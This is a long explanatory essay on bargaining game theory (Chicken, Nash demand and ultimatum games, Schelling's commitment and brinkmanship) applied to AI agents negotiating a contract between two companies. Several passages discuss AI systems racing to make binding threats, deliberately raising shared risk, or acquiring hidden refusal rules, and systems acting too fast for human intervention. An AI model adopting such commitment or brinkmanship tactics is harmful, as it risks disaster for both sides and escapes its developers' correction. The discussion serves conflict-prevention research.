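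The list also includes preferences that make conflict more likely, such as spite. Clifton suggests that training could produce spite if it rewards agents for outscoring their opponents. A two-by-two game can represent spite through its payoffs. Suppose each agent in Chicken subtracts half of the other company's share from its own. Accepting 3 while the other gets 7 is then worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, which is worse than no deal. An even split is worth 2.5 to each agent, and insisting against an agent that yields is worth 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. These payoffs make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. But changing the payoffs doesn't explain where the spite came from, which was Fearon's complaint about explaining conflict by preferences.

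### Which omissions matter

Every model leaves things out, so a defender of the two games can reply that an omission matters only if it changes the predictions. Fearon accepts this standard for his own formal model, which allows only two possible agreements. He calls this probably the model's most restrictive assumption, asks whether his main result would still hold if the parties could propose compromises, and finds no clear answer in bargaining theory.

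Applying the same test to Chicken and battle of the sexes raises several narrower questions, such as whether the agents can name shares between 3 and 7. If they can, an even split may be stable, and a prediction that one company gets 7 could be wrong even if the predicted failure rate is about right.

Time matters if failed talks can resume. Suppose two agents in battle of the sexes get a second attempt, without penalty, whenever their first drafts don't match. A failed first attempt is then worth 2.1 to each, the average payoff from playing the game once. In the equilibrium where they randomise, each therefore insists 84% of the time at first, up from 70%. The first attempt fails more often, but the chance of ending with no deal falls from 58% to 43%. The one-shot table therefore understates how often the agents insist at first and overstates how often they end with no deal, although it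 correctly predicts that they often fail to agree.

The effect of private information is easier to test in AI systems than in governments, because a researcher can tell both agents each other's true bottom lines and run the negotiation again. If the failures mostly disappear, private information was probably causing them, and neither game's payoff table could have explained them. If they continue, miscoordination becomes a more likely cause.

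Both tables assume that neither agent sees the other's choice before making its own. If the sensor maker's agent could visibly bind itself to insist first, the other agent would do best to accept 3, and the talks would succeed. If both agents could bind themselves at the same moment, both might end up with nothing.

In principle, a large enough table could include all of this, with a row for every plan of offers and replies. Sebenius considered a similar proposal, a "supergame" that specifies every possible issue and party at the outset. He replied that it would define away the fact that negotiators often discover new issues, and new links between issues, as they go.

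Symmetry is an easier problem to fix. When two companies are in equal positions, the theorist has no reason to predict which one gets 7, but a two-by-two table can have unequal payoffs, as in Knight's account of how the side with more to lose comes to accept the smaller share.

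## Chicken as a contest of commitment and risk

Many strategists use Chicken to model how one side wins, rather than how the two sides haggle. A side can win by making itself unable to give way, or by raising a danger that both sides share until the other gives way. Thomas Schelling worked out both tactics during the Cold War.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) set aside the search for deals that benefit everyone and studied the part of bargaining where more for one side means less for the other. One of his examples is two dynamite trucks that meet on a road wide enough for only one. Each driver would back up if he were sure the other wouldn't, and both know this, so the situation alone doesn't determine who reverses. The contract case has the same difficulty, because both agents know that either of them would take 3 rather than nothing. Schelling looked for the answer in bargainers'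 tactics.

### Winning by giving up a choice

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can say he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying. If the seller can see the bet, the best she can do is sell for $16,000.

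The sensor maker could try something similar in Chicken by signing a contract with an outsider that makes it pay 4 whenever its agent yields. Insisting still brings it 7 if the drone maker's agent yields and 0 if that agent insists, but yielding now brings 1 instead of 5 in the first case and −1 instead of 3 in the second. Its agent therefore does better by insisting whatever the other agent does, and the drone maker's agent, seeing this, does best to yield and accept 3. By lowering two of its own payoffs and raising none, the sensor maker gets 7, and it never has to pay the penalty.

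If both companies sign such contracts before either hears of the other's, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both agents insist and neither company gets anything.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) defines a strategic move as one that influences another player's choice by changing what that player expects the mover to do. The usual example is a driver in Chicken who rips out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment* that this turns a one-stage game into a two-stage game, in which one driver commits and the other sees the commitment before deciding whether to swerve. The tactic fails if the other driver isn't looking, or if the first driver has a spare wheel and can still swerve.

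Real commitments are often less binding than throwing away the steering wheel. The seller of the house could find the third party and pay a modest sum to cancel the bet. Union leaders can stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders can't accept less than they have demanded. Schelling noted that they may not know how firmly this commits them. They may also have committed themselves to a wage the employer can't pay.

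According to Schelling, sending an agent can itself be a commitment if the agent's instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them. Both companies already negotiate through agents, but a company that can rewrite its agent's instructions overnight has not committed to much, and the other side can't respond to instructions it can't read.

An AI system might also acquire a commitment that nobody chose as a tactic. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests that a system could come to reject any offer it classes as unfair because such behaviour did well in an evolution-like training process, or because the system imitated people who behave that way. If the drone maker's agent had a hidden rule of this kind against accepting 3, the rule would not help it win, because the sensor maker's agent would discover it only when the talks failed.

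### Winning by raising the risk

Some threats are too drastic to be believable. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other probably won't believe it. Rocking the boat works better, because the boat might tip over even if neither of them wants it to. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, because the person making it doesn't fully control whether the disaster happens.

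Brinkmanship means deliberately creating a risk of this kind. Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, on which anyone may slip and drag down whoever is roped to them. Nobody can tell exactly how dangerous the next step is. He rejected the picture of the brink as a cliff edge, where a person can look down and decide whether to jump.

Suppose the joint product depends on a nervous investor, and the sensor maker's agent makes the dispute public. Each further day of argument now carries a 10% chance that the investor pulls out, leaving both companies with nothing. If the drone maker's agent takes a day to accept 3, the sensor maker can expect 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, more than the 5 from an even split.

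A bigger threat is not always better, because the danger begins before the other side has had time to yield. If the daily risk were above 2/7, or about 29%, the sensor maker would do better to take the even split than to start the process, even if it knew the drone maker would yield the next day. Schelling concluded that in such cases threatening a small risk is better than threatening certain disaster.

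If the drone maker's agent expects the dispute to go on until it yields, waiting another day only puts its 3 at risk. But suppose there is a probability s that the sensor maker will agree to an even split by tomorrow. Waiting one day is then worth 0.9 × (3 + 2s), which is more than 3 if s is above one in six. Schelling thought the tactic could be less dangerous when the process was automatic, because the other side then has less reason to test whether someone will stop it.

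Commitment and brinkmanship are therefore different ways to win. An agent that commits can no longer yield, so if its opponent also insists, failure is certain. In brinkmanship, both agents can usually still yield while the risk rises, and if the investor walks out, neither agent chose that outcome. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* also treat reducing one's freedom of action and manipulating risk as separate ways to make a threat credible. An agent can combine the two by committing itself to a risk. Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel that might start a war on any day, and that its owner could not switch off until the other side complied.

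An agent has to create the risk by acting, not just by announcing it. Schelling pointed out that a government can't just tell its enemy that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure that the war can be kept limited. The uncertainty also has to come from something outside the government's control, such as false alarms or officers acting on delegated authority. If the government remains free to choose whether to fight, the enemy may guess that it would rather not.

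The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard case. In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) model it as a dynamic game of Chicken, which unfolds over time instead of in a single move. In a later version (2023), they put numbers into the model and conclude that the crisis came very close to the brink. The strategist Herman Kahn, who described escalation as a competition in risk-taking, had placed the crisis only on rung 9 of a 44-rung ladder leading to all-out nuclear war, according to a 1965 review in The New York Review of Books. These judgements don't strictly contradict each other, because a rung describes what the two sides are doing, not how likely war is. Still, they suggest that the risk of war is hard to measure, even afterwards.

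The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of nuclear brinkmanship in the late 1980s. In these models, two states take turns choosing whether to back down or raise the chance of disaster, and neither knows the other's resolve, meaning the most risk it would accept. In the contract case, an agent gets 3 by conceding, 7 by winning and 0 if the deal collapses, so it would accept a risk of collapse of up to 4/7, or 57%, to win. If the drone maker also loses 2 in a collapse, its limit falls to 4/9, or 44%. If both limits were known, the drone maker's agent could see that it would lose a contest of risk and might as well concede at the start. Uncertainty about resolve gives each side a reason to keep going and see whether the other backs down.

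### What the payoff table leaves out

The one-shot table for Chicken includes neither commitment nor brinkmanship. Both agents choose once and at the same time, so neither can visibly give up its option to yield beforehand, and the danger has no time to grow. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, the talks fail 16% of the time, but this isn't brinkmanship because each agent finds out that the other insisted only when it is too late to yield.

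Schelling made the same objection to studying such tactics with games in "normal form", meaning as tables of strategies and payoffs. He wrote that by the time a game is in that form, threats and commitments "have all disappeared", along with the communication and timing they depend on.

He also showed how to put opportunities to commit back into the table. He took a game with two rows and two columns, let the column player move first, and gave the row player a chance to commit beforehand. The full table of plans then had 12 rows and 8 columns. A game that started with three rows and three columns and had a few more opportunities to commit would need more than a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) columns.

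Schelling did not object to payoff tables as such. Myerson notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Schelling's book contains many games in normal form, which he analysed by finding their Nash equilibria. A small table can still help work out the consequences of a commitment, as long as the analyst has first decided who can commit, when, and what the other side sees.

### When a commitment may not hold

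In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford developed Schelling's idea into a model in which bargainers try to commit to demands without knowing whether their commitments will hold. If both succeed and their demands are incompatible, they reach an impasse.

A simple version uses the Chicken table. Each agent decides whether to try to commit to insisting on 7, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. Both agents then learn which attempts succeeded. An uncommitted agent yields to a committed one, getting 3 while the committed agent gets 7. Two uncommitted agents get 5 each, and two committed agents get nothing.

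If only one agent attempts to commit, it expects 7q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 2q, which is more than 5, and the other expects 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q. If both attempt, there is a q² chance that both commitments stick and they lose the whole 10, so each expects 5(1 − q²). An agent whose opponent attempts should therefore attempt too if 5 − 5q² is greater than 5 − 2q, which means q is below 0.4.

| Chance that an attempt sticks | Payoff to a lone attempter | Payoff to its opponent | Payoff to each if both attempt | Chance of disaster if both attempt |
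|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.95 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 4.55 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 3.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 100% |

At q = 0.3, each agent does better by trying to commit, whether or not the other tries. Both therefore try, and each has an expected payoff of 4.55, instead of the 5 it would get if neither tried. The choice of whether to try is thus a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the underlying bargaining game is Chicken.

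Above 0.4, the decision whether to attempt a commitment is also a game of Chicken, because each agent wants to commit only if the other doesn't. When commitments always stick, the payoffs are the same as in the original table. Insisting in that table therefore has the same results as a commitment that never fails, although the agents choose without first seeing each other's choice. This may be why people so readily read Chicken as a game of commitment.

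How harmful commitment is depends largely on what would have happened without it. The example assumes that two uncommitted agents split the money evenly. If they instead played the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, worth 4.2 to each, commitment attempts at q = 0.3 would lower each agent's payoff only to about 4.16.

Attempts to commit would help in battle of the sexes. Two uncommitted agents who randomise expect 2.1 each. If both attempt to commit at q = 0.3, each expects about 3.13, and the chance of no deal falls from 58% to 37%. Even an agent that makes no attempt gains from the other's attempt, since accepting 3 is better than 2.1. Torges similarly argues that if one player in this game can credibly commit, the other has nothing to gain by choosing differently, and they coordinate.

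The two games therefore have different implications for whether a developer should want an agent to be able to bind itself. This ability is mostly a danger if the companies would otherwise have found a fair compromise, but it could save the deal if they would have ended up with incompatible drafts.

### Commitment races

If commitments always hold and the other side learns of them at once, the agent that commits first gets 7. Committing becomes dangerous when the news is delayed. Schelling imagined people who bargain by letter and are bound by their promises once they sign. One may sign a demand while the other's is already in the post. Both are then committed to incompatible demands, although each would have given way if the other's letter had arrived earlier.

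Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, finds explanations of war as miscoordination unconvincing unless they show why the parties would end up at a bad outcome when better equilibria exist. Crossed letters offer one reason, because each side had an incentive to commit early, before it could learn what the other had done.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could face the same incentive. The argument concerns agents that judge their options only by the consequences, not by how those options came about. Such an agent will yield to an opponent that has already committed, even if the opponent did so purely to exploit it. Anyone who expects to meet such an agent therefore gains by committing first. If both sides reason this way, they may commit before thinking carefully about what to demand, and the results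 could be disastrous.

Clifton adds that the people overseeing AI systems could be in the race too. A developer might commit its system to carrying out a threat unless the other side meets its demands, hoping to strengthen the system's position before a rival does the same. Torges expects a close race between developers to resemble a game with simultaneous moves, because each may commit before seeing the other's choice. If one developer is well ahead, the other can adapt to its choice.

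More intelligence might not solve this. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have guaranteed a peaceful end to the Cuban crisis, since skill at bargaining doesn't determine which of several acceptable deals to choose. If the two sides try to agree on a rule for choosing, each rule will favour one of them, so they will have to bargain over the rule as well.

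*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) takes the opposite view, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The post first argued that an agent can protect itself by committing before it simulates its opponent, so that a prediction of the opponent's demand can't sway it. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and narrowed the claim. If both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed method might still prevent a disaster. In the contract case, that would help with demands of 5.5 and 5, but it would not stop the race.

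All of this assumes that AI systems can bind themselves in ways others can check. A company that can retrain its agent or switch it off can still back down, and its rival may know that. The worry is more serious for systems that control their own successors or act too quickly for anyone to intervene.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems would be safer if they could inspect each other. Clifton gives an argument for each side. A country that watches another closely will probably notice it building a doomsday device, a machine that would carry out a catastrophic threat automatically, and can respond before the device is finished. But inspection could also encourage commitments, because a driver in Chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

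In the worked example with q = 0.3, suppose the two agents attempt to commit one after the other, and the second sees whether the first attempt stuck before deciding whether to try. This transparency removes the 9% chance of disaster, because the second agent will not try to commit against an agent that already has. But it also gives an advantage to the agent that goes first, which expects 5.18 while the other expects 4.82. The advantage grows as commitments become more reliable, and if they always stick, the figures become 7 and 3.

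The worst arrangement may therefore be partial or delayed transparency, as with the letters, where each side expects the other to see its commitment eventually but can't yet see whether the other has made one. A waiting period before commitments became binding would let both sides discover a clash in time, although they might then play Chicken over who should withdraw.

Secrecy is another possible remedy. Schelling noted that negotiators who both fear a stalemate may agree to keep their offers private, so that neither can stake its reputation on them. Societies also limit which commitments people can make. Clifton observes that people who make a threat usually can't ask the law to lock them up if they fail to carry it out.

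### Recognising brinkmanship in an agent

An agent that always insists in Chicken may be a naive learner whose training partner happened to learn to yield. Brinkmanship would be a better description if the agent raised a risk that both sides share, and the other side could see the risk rising and yielded because of it.

For the first sign, the sensor maker's agent in the contract case would have to do something that makes the investor more likely to leave, such as making the dispute public. A message warning of disaster would not be enough. Even if no disaster followed, the risk could have been real. Schelling compared this to Russian roulette, which doesn't become safe because someone has survived one round. With AI agents, a researcher can repeat the negotiation many times and measure how often the deal collapses.

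The second sign requires the drone maker's agent to have information about the risk while it can still accept 3. An experiment with a single round of simultaneous choices can't meet this condition, however often the agents insist.

To check for the third sign, the researcher could run the same negotiation twice, once with the investor's growing doubts visible to the drone maker's agent and once with them hidden. If the agent accepts 3 just as often when the doubts are hidden, something other than brinkmanship is making it yield.

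## Fixed splits or open demands: the Nash demand and ultimatum games

The house buyer in Schelling's example could choose which price to commit to, but the payoff table in Chicken or battle of the sexes fixes the larger share at 7 and the smaller at 3. Most negotiators can propose figures in between, so the predictions of either game may depend heavily on the two numbers the analyst picked.

The Nash demand game drops this restriction. Both agents name a share at the same time, and each can name any share. If the two demands add up to 10 or less, each company gets what its agent asked for, and any remainder is lost. If they add up to more than 10, neither company gets anything.

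### An equilibrium at every split

Suppose the sensor maker's agent asks for 6.2 and the drone maker's agent asks for 3.8. Either agent would get nothing if it asked for more, and would get less if it asked for less. Neither can gain by changing its demand alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same holds for 7 and 3, 5 and 5, and every other pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10. The demand game therefore has infinitely many efficient equilibria, and the two agents rank them in opposite orders.

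Van Essen (2014) points out in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors* that the Nash demand game also has equilibria in which the talks fail. If both agents ask for all 10, neither can gain by asking for less, because the other has left nothing.

Assuming that the agents are rational hardly narrows this down. An example from *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) carries over to the two companies. The sensor maker's agent asks for 9 because it expects the other to ask for 1. The drone maker's agent asks for 7.5 because it expects a demand of 2.5. Each demand is the best reply to what that agent expects, but the talks still fail. Yet Alexander and Skyrms report that people who play the game from equal positions in experiments always split the money equally.

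### How Nash chose one division

John Nash wanted a theory that would pick a single outcome. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) reaches one in two ways, from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. The 1953 journal version deals with the many equilibria by what Nash called smoothing. The chance of a deal falls quickly but continuously as the total demanded rises above 10, rather than dropping straight to zero. It is as if neither agent knew exactly how much money there was.

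To see why this helps, suppose that asking for another 0.1 lowers the chance of a deal by 2 percentage points. An agent that stands to get 7 would gain 0.1 but lose about 2% of 7, or 0.14, so it should ask for less. An agent that stands to get 3 would lose only 0.06, so it should ask for more. If each stands to get 5, the loss of 0.1 cancels the gain, so neither has a reason to change its demand.

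In general, let h(s) be the chance that demands totalling s succeed. If the sensor maker's agent asks for a and the other asks for b, the first expects a × h(a + b). At its best choice, a small change in a makes no difference to this product, which requires

h + a × h′ = 0, so a = −h/h′,

where h′ is the rate at which the chance changes as the total rises. The same calculation for the other agent gives b = −h/h′. Both demands equal the same quantity, so they equal each other, and as the uncertainty shrinks they approach 5 and 5.

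Now suppose the sensor maker has another customer who would bring it 2 if the talks failed. It then risks only what the deal adds to that 2, so the condition becomes a − 2 = b. With a total of 10, the sensor maker gets 6 and the drone maker gets 4.

This is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of what each side gains over its fallback. At 6 and 4 the product is 4 × 4 = 16. At 7 and 3 it is 5 × 3 = 15, and at 3 and 7 it is 1 × 7 = 7. In a game that offers only the last two contracts, 7 and 3 is the better one by this measure, but the solution itself isn't available. Chicken adds the even split, which isn't the solution either, because its product is 3 × 5 = 15, the same as at 7 and 3.

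The fallback has a stranger effect on Chicken's mixed equilibrium. With 2 instead of 0 in the sensor maker's half of the bottom-right cell, its agent is indifferent between insisting and yielding when

7(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 2p, so p = 2/3.

The drone maker's agent must therefore insist two times in three, up from 40%, while the sensor maker's agent still insists 40% of the time. The sensor maker's expected payoff falls from 4.2 to about 3.67. A better alternative has left it worse off, which is hard to believe of any real negotiation. (Learning agents avoid this oddity. If both start out insisting half the time, the sensor maker's agent learns to insist and the other learns to yield, as in Knight's account.)

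Nash's axioms lead to the same division without any model of the talks. They require an efficient outcome, equal treatment of players in equal positions, no dependence on the units in which each side measures its payoff, and no change if someone removes options that the players wouldn't have chosen. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) uses the Nash bargaining solution in training to help decide which opponents an agent practises against. Two players bargain over books, hats and basketballs that they value differently, and neither knows the other's values. When the best agents played with people, the product of the two sides' gains was about the same as when people played with each other.

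The smoothing argument has had critics since the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called it ingenious but did not see why it was relevant. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, show that the usual proofs build equal treatment into the smoothing. If the smoothing gives one player's payoff more weight, a different division becomes the stable one. For any efficient division in which both sides get something, some choice of weights singles it out as the stable one. So whether uncertainty favours the even split depends on what kind of uncertainty the two sides face.

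Some natural kinds of uncertainty do favour an even split. In Van Essen's model, a buyer and a seller send their prices through an intermediary that adds a small random error to each. The model has exactly one equilibrium with trade, which approaches an equal split of the surplus as the errors shrink, though equilibria without trade also remain. Van Essen has in mind online markets, where traders may not know a program's rounding rules or bugs. In Rasmusen's game, each player chooses how tough to be, and extra toughness always raises the risk of breakdown. This also leads to an even split, except that a player who dislikes risk more ends up with less.

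### What learning adds

None of these arguments explains how agents that have never heard of Nash would arrive at his solution. Alexander and Skyrms studied this by simulating large populations that repeatedly divide ten dimes. People meet strangers at random, and demands that earn more than average become more common, in proportion to their success. They ran the simulation from 100,000 randomly chosen starting mixtures of demands.

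| Where the population ends up | Runs | Average for each player | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks for 5 | 62,209 | 5 | none |
| Some ask for 4, others for 6 | 27,469 | 4 | 20% |
| Some ask for 3, others for 7 | 8,801 | 3 | 40% |
| Some ask for 2, others for 8 | 1,483 | 2 | 60% |
| Some ask for 1, others for 9 | 38 | 1 | 80% |

In each mixture, the lower demand always succeeds. The mixture lasts only if the higher demand earns the same on average, so everyone's average payoff equals the lower demand. The mixture of 3 and 7 is the mixed equilibrium of the small Nash demand game from earlier.

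A population that could ask only for 3 or 7 would always end up in a mixture of the two, losing 40% of the surplus. With the full set of demands, the average loss across all the runs is about 10%. Alexander and Skyrms also varied how finely the players could divide the money. In every case, more than half the runs ended in the even split, and the next most common result was the mixture nearest to it. With a hundred pennies, that mixture consists of demands for 49 and 51, and it wastes only 2%.

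The economist Peyton Young asked what happens if people occasionally try a demand at random. Eventually enough of them experiment at once to push the population out of its current custom, and pushing it into the even split is much easier than pushing it out. As experiments become rarer, the share of time the population spends at the even split approaches 100%. *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (Young 1993) also covers two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, whose long-run custom is a version of the Nash solution that favours the side with more past deals to learn from.

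However, the long run can be very long. In a population of 10,000 that is stuck asking for 4 and 6, a third of the people ask for 6. Asking for 5 becomes better than asking for 4 only when fewer than a fifth ask for 6. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that 1,334 of the people asking for 6 would have to switch to 5 at the same moment to bring the share that low.

The even split took over much faster when they placed the 10,000 players on a grid, where each bargained with eight neighbours and copied the most successful one. This happened in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 rounds of copying on average. A player inside a cluster of fives makes eight deals worth 5 and earns 40. A player at the cluster's edge who asks for 6 can make at most five deals and earn 30, so nobody has a reason to copy the higher demand.

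But an unequal custom can also take hold instead of the even split, even when everyone is free to ask for half. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) let agents demand 30%, 50% or 70%, the two shares in the contract example plus the even split. Each agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded and usually makes the demand that would have done best against them, but occasionally it chooses at random.

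Some of the simulated societies settle on equal shares. Others fall into a "fractious" state, in which agents ask for 30 or 70 and have never learned to compromise. The average agent in this state gets only about a quarter of the pie, and one such state lasted more than a billion periods.

An agent that remembers only opponents who asked for 30 or 70 has no reason to try 50, just as an agent facing a random mix of 3 and 7 has no reason to ask for 5. An AI agent whose training partners all asked for 3 or 7 would be in the same position, so allowing it to ask for 5 wouldn't be enough to make it do so.

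Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent one of two visible tags, dark or light, that had no bearing on its abilities. In one run, agents with the same tag came to share equally, while dark agents took 70 when dealing with light ones. This custom arose by chance alone, but once it existed, light agents had good reason to expect tough demands and give in to them. Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, reworked the model with a more elaborate account of how agents think, and found that they strengthen existing biases and keep them for a long time, but that classes do not emerge from nothing. In both versions, a 7 to 3 outcome can survive without a payoff table that rules out the alternatives. The labels "sensor maker" and "drone maker" could serve as tags in the same way.

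### A compromise, or more ways to miss each other

Those populations had thousands of encounters to form a custom. Two companies' agents may interact only with each other, or may not meet until after training.

*The Invention of New Strategies in Bargaining Games* (Freeborn 2022) simulated two learners that had to discover their own demands. At the start, each could ask for everything, ask for nothing or invent a new demand at random. Each learner chose an option with a probability proportional to the total reward that option had earned it, a rule from the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. The learners found compromises, but often unequal ones. Over 100,000 rounds they wasted about 15% of the resource, and on average one learner's reward exceeded the other's by a fifth of the whole.

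More capable learners coordinate better. In Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022), *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, two programs split 10 Czech crowns in each of 60 rounds. They exchanged no messages and saw only each other's past demands. Each planned ten rounds ahead and built a statistical model of how the other reacted. Their demands were compatible in 92% of rounds on average, compared with about 77% without learning. When they first had 30 practice rounds against each other, this rose to 97%.

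These programs were not purely selfish, however, because their reward also included a penalty for any gap between the total demanded and 10. Guy and colleagues varied the weight of this penalty. When both programs gave it at least half the weight, they always agreed, even without learning. In the least favourable setting, even programs that learned agreed in only 52% of rounds. The experiment is good evidence that agents can negotiate through demands alone, but weaker evidence that selfish agents will do so.

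Extra options can hurt agents that have never met. Suppose each company trains its agent by self-play, and each run is equally likely to end in any of nine conventions, from "1 for the sensor maker, 9 for the drone maker" to the reverse. When the agents meet, their demands exceed 10 in 36 of the 81 possible pairings, or 44%, and each agent gets about 2.0 on average. With only two conventions, 7 to 3 and 3 to 7, their demands exceed 10 in a quarter of meetings, and each agent gets 3.25 on average.

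Results improve if one of the added options stands out. Suppose four training runs in five end at the even split and the rest divide equally between 7 to 3 and 3 to 7. The failure rate drops to 17%, and the average rises to almost 4. So open demands lead to compromise when both sides already lean towards the same one, but otherwise mostly add ways to fail to agree. Language models may lean towards even splits because the human writing they learned from favours them, unless the two sides have different ideas of what is fair.

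Chicken and battle of the sexes are therefore a poor guide to how often agents fail to agree or how they divide the surplus.

### One side makes the offer

In the demand game, neither agent sees the other's demand before making its own. In the ultimatum game, one agent, the proposer, moves first and names a split. The responder sees the proposal and either accepts it, so that each gets the proposed share, or refuses it, so that both get nothing.

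Suppose the sensor maker's agent proposes a split in whole millions. If it offers 1 million, the drone maker's agent gets 1 million by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it should accept. The proposer can anticipate this and ask for 9 million. With smaller units, it could ask for 9.9 or 9.99 million. The standard prediction is that the responder accepts almost any offer and the proposer takes almost everything.

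The drone maker's agent could announce that it will refuse anything below 4. If the proposer believed this, it would offer 4, and neither could gain by changing its plan alone. In this sense, the ultimatum game has as many Nash equilibria as the demand game. But the threat isn't credible in a single play, because an agent offered 3 would lose 3 by refusing and would have no later round in which a reputation for toughness could make up for the loss. Game theorists therefore usually also require subgame perfection, which eliminates the threat by requiring each player's plan to still be its best choice at every point the game could reach.

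The proposer in the ultimatum game has power because it makes the final offer. *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) describes the game as the one-round case of a longer exchange of offers. If the responder can refuse and make a final counter-offer, the advantage passes to the responder.

The proposer is like a Chicken player who has thrown out the steering wheel. It has made a demand that it can't take back, the other side has seen it, and only the other side can still prevent the crash. But a player who commits to insisting in the Chicken table gets 7, the highest payoff available, whereas the proposer chooses how much to demand and can get 9 or more from the same commitment.

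Fixing the larger share at 7 therefore hides how much a side could gain by committing first, and so how strong the incentive to race is. This is not a problem if 7 is the most that the other side would ever concede, as in the example based on Baliga and Sjöström's model. A proposer would also stop at 7 if the responder had a fallback of 3.

### Why people and learners refuse

People don't play as the theory predicts. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money, and responders refused 16% of offers. With 10 to divide, that is an offer of about 4, much closer to the even split of the demand game than to the predicted crumbs. (The 16% happens to match Chicken's mixed equilibrium, but the cause is different, since these responders knew exactly what they were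 turning down.)

A selfish proposer can make a generous offer if low offers are more likely to be refused, so the refusals are what need explaining. Suppose two players are dividing 10, and responders refuse an offer of 2 half the time and an offer of 4 one time in ten. A purely selfish proposer expects 0.5 × 8 = 4 from offering 2 and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 from offering 4, so it offers 4.

Two papers from 1995 showed that departures from the standard prediction could persist even if players had no preference for fairness. Roth and Erev, in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, applied their learning rule to the ultimatum game and found that play stayed well away from that prediction for as long as an experiment might last.

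Responders learn slowly to accept small offers because each acceptance adds so little weight. Suppose a responder starts with a weight of 10 on accepting an offer of 1 and a weight of 10 on refusing it. Each acceptance adds only 1, so after 20 acceptances it still refuses 25% of the time. With an offer of 4, it would reach the same point after five acceptances. Meanwhile, a proposer earns nothing when its demand for 9 is refused, while its smaller demands keep gaining weight. By the time the responder has learned to accept 1, the proposer may have largely stopped offering it.

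In *Learning to Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson studied populations of proposers and responders. When almost every proposer makes a decent offer, a responder who would refuse a poor one rarely has to. If one offer in a hundred is a poor one worth 1, refusing poor offers lowers a responder's average payoff by only 0.01 per encounter. This loss is so small that random variation in behaviour can keep such responders in the population, provided the variation affects responders more than proposers.

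Trained neural networks have found similar tactics. Chang trained negotiators with one network for making offers and another for accepting them. Against some opponents that reacted to their behaviour, these agents used threats that classical theory would call non-credible, and got fairer results. (An opponent-shaping learner might go further and refuse on purpose, to teach the proposer to offer more.)

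The word "credible" also fits a trained agent awkwardly. The standard argument assumes that a responder reconsiders when it sees the offer, but an agent with a fixed policy may not. If training left it with a habit of refusing 3, it will refuse 3. Its threat to refuse is then effective, as long as the proposer knows about it. If the proposer has never met such an agent and asks for 7, the deal fails.

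### When the stakes cannot be divided

The best defence of modelling only two fixed options is that some disputes have only two. The companies may have to adopt one technical standard or the other, and perhaps nobody can move money between them to even out the gains. If one standard gives the companies 7 and 3 and the other gives them 3 and 7, an analyst who lets the agents ask for 6 and 4 is modelling a split that isn't available.

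In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell replies that the parties can still divide the chance of winning. Axtell and colleagues make the same point in a footnote about a bus seat, which two people can share by each having an equal chance of sitting in it. In the contract case, suppose a random draw selects the sensor maker's standard with probability 0.75. The sensor maker can then expect 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6, and the drone maker can expect 4. This is the Nash solution when the sensor maker has a fallback of 2, which neither table could represent.

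This weakens the defence, because if the odds can take any value, the agents have to agree on them, and each will want odds that favour it. They are then playing something like the demand game, but demanding probabilities instead of millions.

Powell was mainly concerned with war over a prize that only one side can hold, like the holy site worth 10 in the earlier example. Each side could expect 3 from war but 5 from a fair coin toss. If the armies were unequal, the two sides could set the odds to match their chances in war, or stage a simulated contest that each would win as often as the real one. Each would keep the same chance of victory and avoid the destruction. Powell concluded that an indivisible prize doesn't explain a war by itself, so we still need to explain why the parties can't commit to such a lottery.

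For the lottery to work, both sides must trust that the draw is fair. If they use a simulated contest, they must also accept that it reproduces the real odds, which may require them to reveal strengths they would rather hide. The loser must then honour the result, which is as doubtful here as it was for the holy site if the loser would do better by walking away. If the sensor maker's fallback were 4, it would enter a draw worth 6 on average, but it would lose a quarter of the time and then do better by leaving.

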